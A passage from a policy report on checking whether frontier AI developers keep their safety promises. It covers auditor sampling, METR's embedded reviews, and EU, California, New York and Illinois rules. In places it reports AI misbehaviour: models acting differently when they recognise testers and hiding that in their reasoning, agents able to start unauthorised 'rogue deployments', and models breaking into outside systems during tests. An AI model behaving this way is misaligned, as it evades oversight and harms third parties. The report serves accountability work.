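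| A named official compares the result with the threshold and signs | The signed decision and the messages leading up to it | Interviews the official and the testers separately |
| The release system blocks any launch without the signed report | The system's settings and a log of overrides | Tries to launch a dummy model without a report |
| The named safeguards run from launch day onwards | A dated history of the filter settings | Compares the history with the live product |

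Next the auditor decides how many releases to check. Suppose the company skipped the gate for 2 of the 12. If the auditor picks 4 releases at random, 8 remain unchecked. The first skipped release has an 8/12 chance of being among those 8, and the second then has a 7/11 chance, so the auditor misses both 42% of the time. If the auditor checks 8 releases, the chance of missing both is 4/12 × 3/11, or 9%. It takes 9 checks to bring the chance below 5%.

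A clean result from 4 releases is therefore weak evidence that the company never skipped the gate. With only 12 releases in total, the auditor should compare the dates for all of them, which takes little time, and save sampling for expensive steps such as repeating a laboratory test. The company shouldn't know in advance which releases the auditor will choose. The auditor could also pick some deliberately, such as those the company rushed out after a rival's announcement.

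Sampling from the company's register of releases can't reveal a release that was never entered in it. Suppose the register lists 12 releases but omits a thirteenth, a version adapted for one large customer. The auditor could check all 12 and find no problems without learning that the thirteenth exists. The auditor needs a second list, drawn from records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as customer invoices, server logs and the permissions that control who can use which model.

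Brundage and colleagues would also track computing use to look for models that auditors haven't seen, and they suggest rewarding employees who report omissions. The tracking, which they call compute accounting, should work better for a large training run than for a small adaptation of an existing model, which may use too little computing to stand out. Brundage and colleagues treat completeness as one of the main unsolved problems at the higher levels. An auditor at AAL-2 should say openly that the list came from the company.

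To check whether the company reported its results honestly, the auditor repeats one of its tests with the same stored version of the model, the same questions and the same number of attempts, then compares the scores. A difference of a point or two means little, because answers vary between runs. If the auditor's score is much higher, that would suggest that the company's testers made a weak effort or reported only the runs that made the model look safe. The auditor should then add private questions, because a model can learn the answers to a familiar test. The company has to agree not to keep those questions or train on them. Auditors can include distinctive marker text among the questions, which would later reveal whether a model had seen them.

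Models may also change their behaviour when they recognise a tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone. An auditor who repeats a company's test under a recognisable name might therefore get the same misleading score.

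The auditor might ask testers whether anyone pressed them to finish early, what they do when a score falls just short of the threshold, and whether the launch team has ever gone ahead based on an informal message. Interviewing staff separately makes it harder for them to agree on a story. If a tester says that testing continued for a week after the date on the report, the auditor can look for the later results in the logs.

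Finally, the auditor has to confirm that customers are using the model that the testers examined. Matching digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the weights, would show that two files are identical, but these files should differ because the testers used a version with its refusals removed. The auditor therefore has to trace both versions through the training logs to the model staff made them from, and check that nobody added new abilities to the public one afterwards. The auditor can also send both versions the same harmless questions and compare the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures in AAL-2, but they warn that researchers don't yet know the method's limits and have done little work on detecting changes to filters or hidden instructions.

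If every check succeeds, the auditor can say that the company ran the tests, reported them fairly and respected the gate in the releases examined. The review designed by Homewood and colleagues excludes questions of adequacy, such as whether the tests were hard enough to detect a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and standards of success, so an audit could cover some of these questions.

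### Objections and replies

#### Could auditors leak the secrets?

Giving more people access increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how risky auditors are, but the theft of model weights could do far more harm than most corporate leaks.

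Most of the proposed protections are ordinary. Companies can vet auditors much as they vet new employees, record every file an auditor opens, and keep the most sensitive papers in a reading room. They can issue monitored laptops or require auditors to work on site. They can divide access, so one specialist sees the biology results and another sees the security arrangements. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest.

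Banks and defence contractors have relied on measures like these for years, which is good reason to think they reduce the risk. But neither paper offers evidence on whether these measures would stop a determined foreign intelligence service from recruiting an auditor at an AI developer.

The more technical protections are much less mature. In one approach, the auditor's tests and the company's model run inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so that neither side sees the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing it. Brundage and colleagues say these proofs need to become far more efficient before anyone can use them at scale.

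#### Is it too expensive?

Besides the auditor's fees, an audit takes time from lawyers, who check documents, and from senior staff, who sit through interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditor, involving lawyers early, and running an internal review first to fix obvious problems. These are established practices and should save time. But if staff tidy up the records during the internal review, just before the auditor arrives, those records won't show how the program normally works. The auditor should also ask for the internal review and the original records.

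Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will make audits cheaper, but concede that rising risks may require more testing and cancel out the savings. Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for the largest ones, because some of the auditing work is the same whatever the company's size.

#### Will staff speak openly?

Besides fearing for their jobs and pay, employees may worry that talking to an auditor would break their confidentiality agreements. The suggested remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear guidance on what staff may legally say. All of these are worth having, but anonymity offers little protection in a team of five biology testers, where managers can guess who complained. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. These incentives could backfire, because an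 employee who loses money when an auditor finds a breach has a reason to hide it. Nobody has shown that these remedies work at a frontier developer.

Long contact between auditors and staff could encourage staff to talk, but it also risks weakening the auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

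#### Could a clean report mislead people?

A mistaken approval may be worse than no audit, because people become less cautious. To reduce this risk, the two papers recommend that an audit report state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and which changes would make its findings out of date. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

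Clear labels help careful readers. But Brundage and colleagues themselves describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. There is no evidence yet that customers or politicians would understand the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 any better. The paper also expects companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but a favourable report may then describe a program that was failing when the auditor arrived, so reports should include the failures the company corrected.

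#### Are there enough auditors?

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Under the Accord, six companies are looking for auditors at the same time, and METR is already working with at least two of them. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity, joint teams of large and small firms, and extra training for academic researchers. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit. None of these measures will produce many experienced auditors by the Accord's deadline at the end of December.

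Scarcity also weakens independence. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares but letting other team members hold them if they disclose it. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees raises concern. A firm that worked only for six frontier developers and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each, so the paper suggests that AI may need a looser limit. It also argues that companies should stop paying their auditors directly, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

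### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want a new body to oversee AI auditors as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees financial auditors in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It is a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes bad work.

The AI version would accredit auditors, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation if necessary. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency and compete for specialists, but a government would have to approve its standards. The overseer could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. To check the biological weapons promise, the second team could choose a different sample of releases and repeat a different test. If it found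 a skipped gate, the overseer could ask whether the first team had been unlucky, careless or too friendly with the developer.

The proposal includes some defences against capture. The body would get its money from several sources, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board. More than one government might appoint and remove board members. The proposal also describes a public website that would show each developer's policies, its lead auditor and its latest audit conclusions.

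An overseer would fill one of the gaps in the Accord, but the comparison with accounting makes an AI overseer look more practical than it is, because it would have to write many of its rules first. It would also compete with the auditors for the same small group of experts. It would need legislation before it could fine firms, which its proponents accept may take time.

Until then, they suggest softer pressure, including public assessments of each audit's quality. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a nonprofit research institute that plans to do some of this work and run a few trial audits. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for outside evaluators that covers issues like access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one. AVERI has no power to punish anyone. Its donors include AIUC, the company behind the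 AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. Several AI developers have also offered it free use of their models.

### Has anyone carried out an AAL-2 audit?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. No developer or auditor appears to have published an audit at that level since, although two companies have begun to allow the kind of access such an audit needs.

METR's work at Anthropic has come closest. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This directly tested whether certain controls worked, but it was short and covered only part of the company. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members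 and that the company can't veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

This level of access looks like AAL-2 or better. METR could plausibly do most of the checks on the biological weapons promise, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. That resembles the mix of specialists and professional firms that Homewood and colleagues recommend. But an AAL-2 audit takes months, and the assurance it gives depends on what the auditors examine and how much they verify themselves. METR will have to show in its published findings whether its team compared dates, repeated tests and looked for missing models.

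OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a developer can satisfy the Accord while giving evaluators less access than employees have.

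Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. It warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence decisions about new models. The developer still decides whether to launch a model, even if an evaluator reports that a biology test was late.

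The developer also keeps some control over what the public reads. Anthropic may redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, though Amodei has said it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues propose that an arbitrator or standard-setting body settle such disputes. For now, METR and Anthropic have to settle them themselves, and METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for its access.

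## The case for inspection by public regulators

If the law allows, a public regulator can demand documents from a developer and fine it for refusing or for sending false ones, so the regulator's access doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. If a company refuses a request from an auditor it hired, the auditor can only complain, report the refusal or resign. Governments inspect banks and nuclear plants this way, and some people want them to inspect AI developers too.

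The European Union has gone furthest toward inspection by public regulators. US states mostly require developers to publish documents, and the federal government tests some models before release if the developer agrees.

### What a public authority can do that a hired auditor can't

The power to compel evidence matters most when a company has something to hide. Suppose a checker asks for the dated results of every biology test from the past year, and the company's lawyers offer a summary. A regulator can insist on the originals. Even if it rarely does, staff will keep better records when they know someone could demand them.

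A regulator can also compare companies. An auditor with one client may not know whether the client's tests are weaker than a rival's, and confidentiality agreements limit what auditors can share. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright. If five developers each spent hundreds of hours trying to draw dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and a sixth spent ten hours, a regulator could ask the sixth to explain the difference. There is no agreed standard for a good test, so the practice of the most careful companies is a useful benchmark.

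The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. It has opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. A customer's complaint about a specially adapted model could expose a release that the developer left out of its register.

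Penalties for lying make managers' statements stronger evidence. A signed declaration that every model went through testing is weak evidence if a false one has no consequences, but a large potential fine makes it stronger.

A regulator answers to elected politicians, who can question its leaders and change its powers. The people a biological attack would harm may never have used the developer's products or owned its shares, so they have no influence over the auditor it chooses, but they can vote for the politicians who oversee the regulator.

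### The European Union: documents and government evaluations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance in another way.

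The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each new model, it also sends the Office a report describing the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. At least once a year, it must assess for itself whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. After a serious incident, the company has between 2 and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm.

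Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

Article 91, in the European Commission's amended text, lets officials request the documents the Act requires and any other information they need to assess compliance. They can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets them evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if they want to investigate a systemic risk.

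Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can request access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on, and everything that the developer's employees can reach. They can also tell the company to switch off logging that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

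To check the promise on biological weapons, the AI Office could request the dated test results for each release, find out who approved the launch, and repeat a test on a version of the model with its refusals removed. These are many of the checks an auditor would make at AAL-2.

But the Office's powers mainly cover documents and models. Neither article nor the July regulation gives officials the right to visit a developer's offices unannounced or to require its testers to answer questions in private. Officials can invite the company to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards, but that doesn't let them find out what a nervous employee would say alone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Office may therefore struggle to examine a powerful model that a developer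 keeps for its own staff.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

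The July regulation gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts this period, with an overall limit of ten years. This helps when evidence emerges late, for example from someone who has left the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that an EU draft from October lists six steps that would restart a five-year period, again with a ten-year limit.

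### California: published promises and a ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and the security of model weights.

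A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, so a voluntary promise about biological weapons becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or the standard of testing, and the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

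With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. State officials therefore get some information about internal models that the European definition may exclude, but only what the developer reports.

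SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that it had tested every model when its managers knew it had skipped one, the attorney general would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the managers had reasonably relied on a faulty register.

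Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without anyone being injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A model breaking into another company's systems might not count if nobody was hurt. Skipping a biology test isn't an incident, so a safety program could fail repeatedly without the developer having to report anything.

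Whistleblowers could reveal such failures. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation or a serious danger to the public. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company can't use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions may be the most useful part of the law for checking a safety program, since the biology testers know whether they finished on time. But an engineer on another team who noticed someone overriding a release block would have to rely on California's general whistleblower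 law.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. The European maximum, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. A company about to launch a valuable product would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

SB 53 doesn't require audits or give any agency the right to inspect a developer or test its models. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required yearly compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but usually needs a tip or a visible contradiction to begin.

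### New York: a similar law with a dedicated office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely follows California's law. It requires companies to publish a framework and obey it, issue a report with each new model, and regularly summarize internal risks. It also bans false statements.

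Developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The Act defines an incident as narrowly as California's law does, and it lacks California's special protection for whistleblowers.

The larger difference is that New York is creating an office for the job within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay for the office and must file a statement with it before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly lists owners and contacts, so it won't help anyone check a biology test. But the office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might ask for a dated list of releases and tests, which would make a skipped test much easier to spot. The Act doesn't give the office an express right to examine models or enter a company's premises.

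The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the law set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Which laws and bills would require an outside audit?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, argues that states are right to start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into law, but a weaker argument against auditing whether a company follows its framework, because an auditor can compare the date of a test with the date of a launch whatever the technology.

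Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other.

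The auditor must see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any significant departures, and the state of the developer's internal controls. For the promise on biological weapons, the audit should establish whether the tests and sign-offs happened, but not necessarily whether the tests were any good, because it is a compliance review.

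The Illinois law also has two practical weaknesses. First, a developer can restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, which would make it harder to compare records from a dozen releases. Second, the developer redacts the state's copy of the audit report. It may redact only for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but officials would struggle to judge a redaction without seeing the removed text. The maximum penalties match New York's.

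The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would fix some of this. It would require a yearly outside check of whether a developer follows its framework. The checker would also examine whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. Officials could read the full report. From 2029, checkers would need state accreditation, and the state would set their minimum access. This would combine private expertise with public power, although the developer would still choose and pay the checker. The bill remains in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this month.

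In September, California enacted two laws that prepare for audits. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws regulate who may audit but don't add an annual audit to SB 53. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

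Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then.

### Federal testing before release

The federal government tests models under a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for examining frontier models before release. Participating developers give the government access up to 30 days before public launch. The order states that this is not a mandatory licence or permit.

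Companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether that version was final and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check which models qualify, what the testers look for or what happens when they find something dangerous. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the arrangement as "secret, voluntary rules". Security may be a good reason to hide the test questions, but it is a weaker reason to hide who must submit a model and who decides on the result.

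Government testers may be better than private ones at some of this work, because they can consult people with classified knowledge of weapons. If they found that a model helped novices make a pathogen, they would have strong evidence that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. But a good result is only weak evidence that the developer's safety program works. Suppose a developer forgets to run its own biology tests, but the model turns out to be harmless and the government correctly reports that it found no danger. The developer's mechanism for blocking the release of untested models is still broken, and the next model might be dangerous.

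A developer with an excellent safety program might submit a dangerous early version of a model for government testing because it wants help finding weaknesses before it decides whether to launch. A bad test result would then show that the program was working. To tell whether a test result reflects a good program or a poor one, the government would need to see the developer's test records, the launch decision and the list of models the developer had not submitted. It would also need to return after launch to check that the safeguards were still running.

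The table compares what the main arrangements require or allow.

| Arrangement | Safety document | Report on practice | Outside audit | Government testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that sign the Code | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | No full audit, but outside testing of many models | Yes, if the Commission orders it | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
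| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, in summary | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in summary | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, with audits from January 2028 | Yes | Yes, in summary | Yes, every year | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Federal order of June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | None for declining to take part |

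### The main difficulties for public inspectors

#### Expertise

Hiring is the obvious obstacle, as Brundage and colleagues warn. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable team of model testers, but a full inspection also needs people who can read system logs, question managers and recognise a misleading record.

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, but they come from the same small pool that developers use. The July regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR might have trouble showing that it is independent because of its ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude some of the people who know most about how these companies work.

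#### Staff numbers

Checking answers from 30 companies is much harder than sending them questions. A regulator with too few staff may end up just reading and accepting summaries, which gives little more assurance than the published reports. New York's charge on developers is a good response because the office's income can grow with its costs. California and Illinois instead send incident reports to emergency agencies that also handle wildfires or floods.

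European governments have also been slow to set up their side of the system. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision. These national bodies mostly deal with other parts of the Act, so the delay doesn't directly weaken the AI Office's checks on frontier models.

#### Secrecy

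A regulator that holds model weights or detailed biology results becomes a target for spies. The EU requires its outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the proposal that private auditors work on site would suit officials too.

Secrecy also makes it harder for voters to judge the regulator. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They plan to publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. These could show how many incidents happened, but not whether a particular company kept its promises or whether officials followed up. A regulator could reveal much more without helping an attacker. It could name the companies it inspected, the controls it checked and the failures it told them to correct.

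#### Political pressure

Politicians can weaken a regulator before it starts work. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and California dropped its audit requirement. Once a law is in force, officials still have to decide whether to use it against companies that bring jobs and tax revenue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the AI Act. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had already complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

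Governments can also be too eager to use their power. In June, the US administration effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on their security. Forlini's account shows that a government can act quickly against a leading developer even when testing is officially voluntary. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it would treat a politically favoured rival the same way. The European procedure offers more protection. Before the Commission fines a company, it must disclose its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

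## Do AI developers follow their own frameworks?

How much checking is worth paying for depends on how far AI developers stray from their own frameworks. If most lapses resemble Anthropic's three-day overrun on its tests, a hired auditor who compares dates will find nearly all of them. People who want auditors to have deep access expect more serious lapses that don't show up in the paperwork. Supporters of public inspection worry that a company with serious problems would hide the evidence or refuse to hand it over.

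Nobody has measured how far AI developers' practices differ from their written frameworks. The available evidence is fragmentary and comes from companies, outside reviewers, journalists and staff. Much of it concerns the break-ins during tests that several developers disclosed in the summer of 2026.

### Scores based on public documents

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

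A zero there means only that a company had published nothing that earned a point; it may still have guarded its weights. A high score is just as hard to interpret. In spring 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to three anonymous sources in the Sun Journal. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model. Someone scoring public documents could see that OpenAI had tested the model, but not how rushed the testers were.

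The 2025 scoring study acknowledges this limit, saying that companies' actions remained highly uncertain two years after the pledge because the wording was vague and nobody had set up a way to monitor progress. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives developers letter grades, also uses companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company scored above C+ in its December 2025 edition. Questionnaires can fill gaps in the public record, but the answers are managers' statements, and neither they nor published policies can show whether a control worked when the company needed it.

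### What METR found with private evidence

METR has produced most of the published evidence from inside these companies. It began by reviewing an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and both METR and Anthropic revised their documents several times during that review. The table shows the terms of METR's main reviews in 2026.

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do to the published text |
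|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact it or veto it |
| Anthropic's claims about automated research, May | The questions in a staff survey, an internal review and some monitoring results | Redact it or veto it |
| AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, May | Each company's most capable internal model and private information about how staff used and monitored it | Redact its own private information, or leave the project without METR saying so |
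| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers | Redact private information, but not the scope and terms of the investigation |

Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, but disputed much of the reasoning. Its main objection was that Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour might have missed problems because the model could tell it was being tested. Other evidence had already revealed minor misbehaviour that the assessment did not catch.

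Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about the other experiments. It recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

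The review of automated research found one weaker piece of evidence, a staff survey. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that could automate research. Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's tests for them to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

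Five of the 16 staff surveyed initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that the survey told staff their answers would help rule the threshold in or out. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them.

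METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible sign that the model could automate research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

A compliance reviewer could easily have approved this process. METR found the weakness by asking for the questionnaire and having people who understood the subject read it. But customers were already using the model when METR's review began, so the review could only have influenced later releases.

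Anthropic could veto these reviews, but this proved less of a problem in practice than it might seem. Anthropic redacted nothing from the second review, and METR rephrased one minor point in the first. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one never appeared. The four-company project was riskier in this respect because a company could leave without anyone knowing.

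In that project, METR asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not yet make it hard to shut down. METR published the report on 19 May. OpenAI later said that one of its agents had left the first note on an unauthorised message board a week before that date.

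METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It pushed back on few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which are probably what a regulator would want most. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Failures during tests

Anthropic and Meta blamed the same contractor for letting their models reach the internet during cybersecurity tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular, which helped run the tests, made the same configuration mistake in three cases at Anthropic and one at Meta. Meta had told its model to attack a fictitious company, but the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and is writing new standards for safe testing.

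The public learned of these cases from the companies. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests took place would have recorded them as completed. An auditor could have found the fault by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment, if the audit covered contractors. A regulator that received reports from both companies might also have noticed that they shared a supplier and warned the supplier's other clients.

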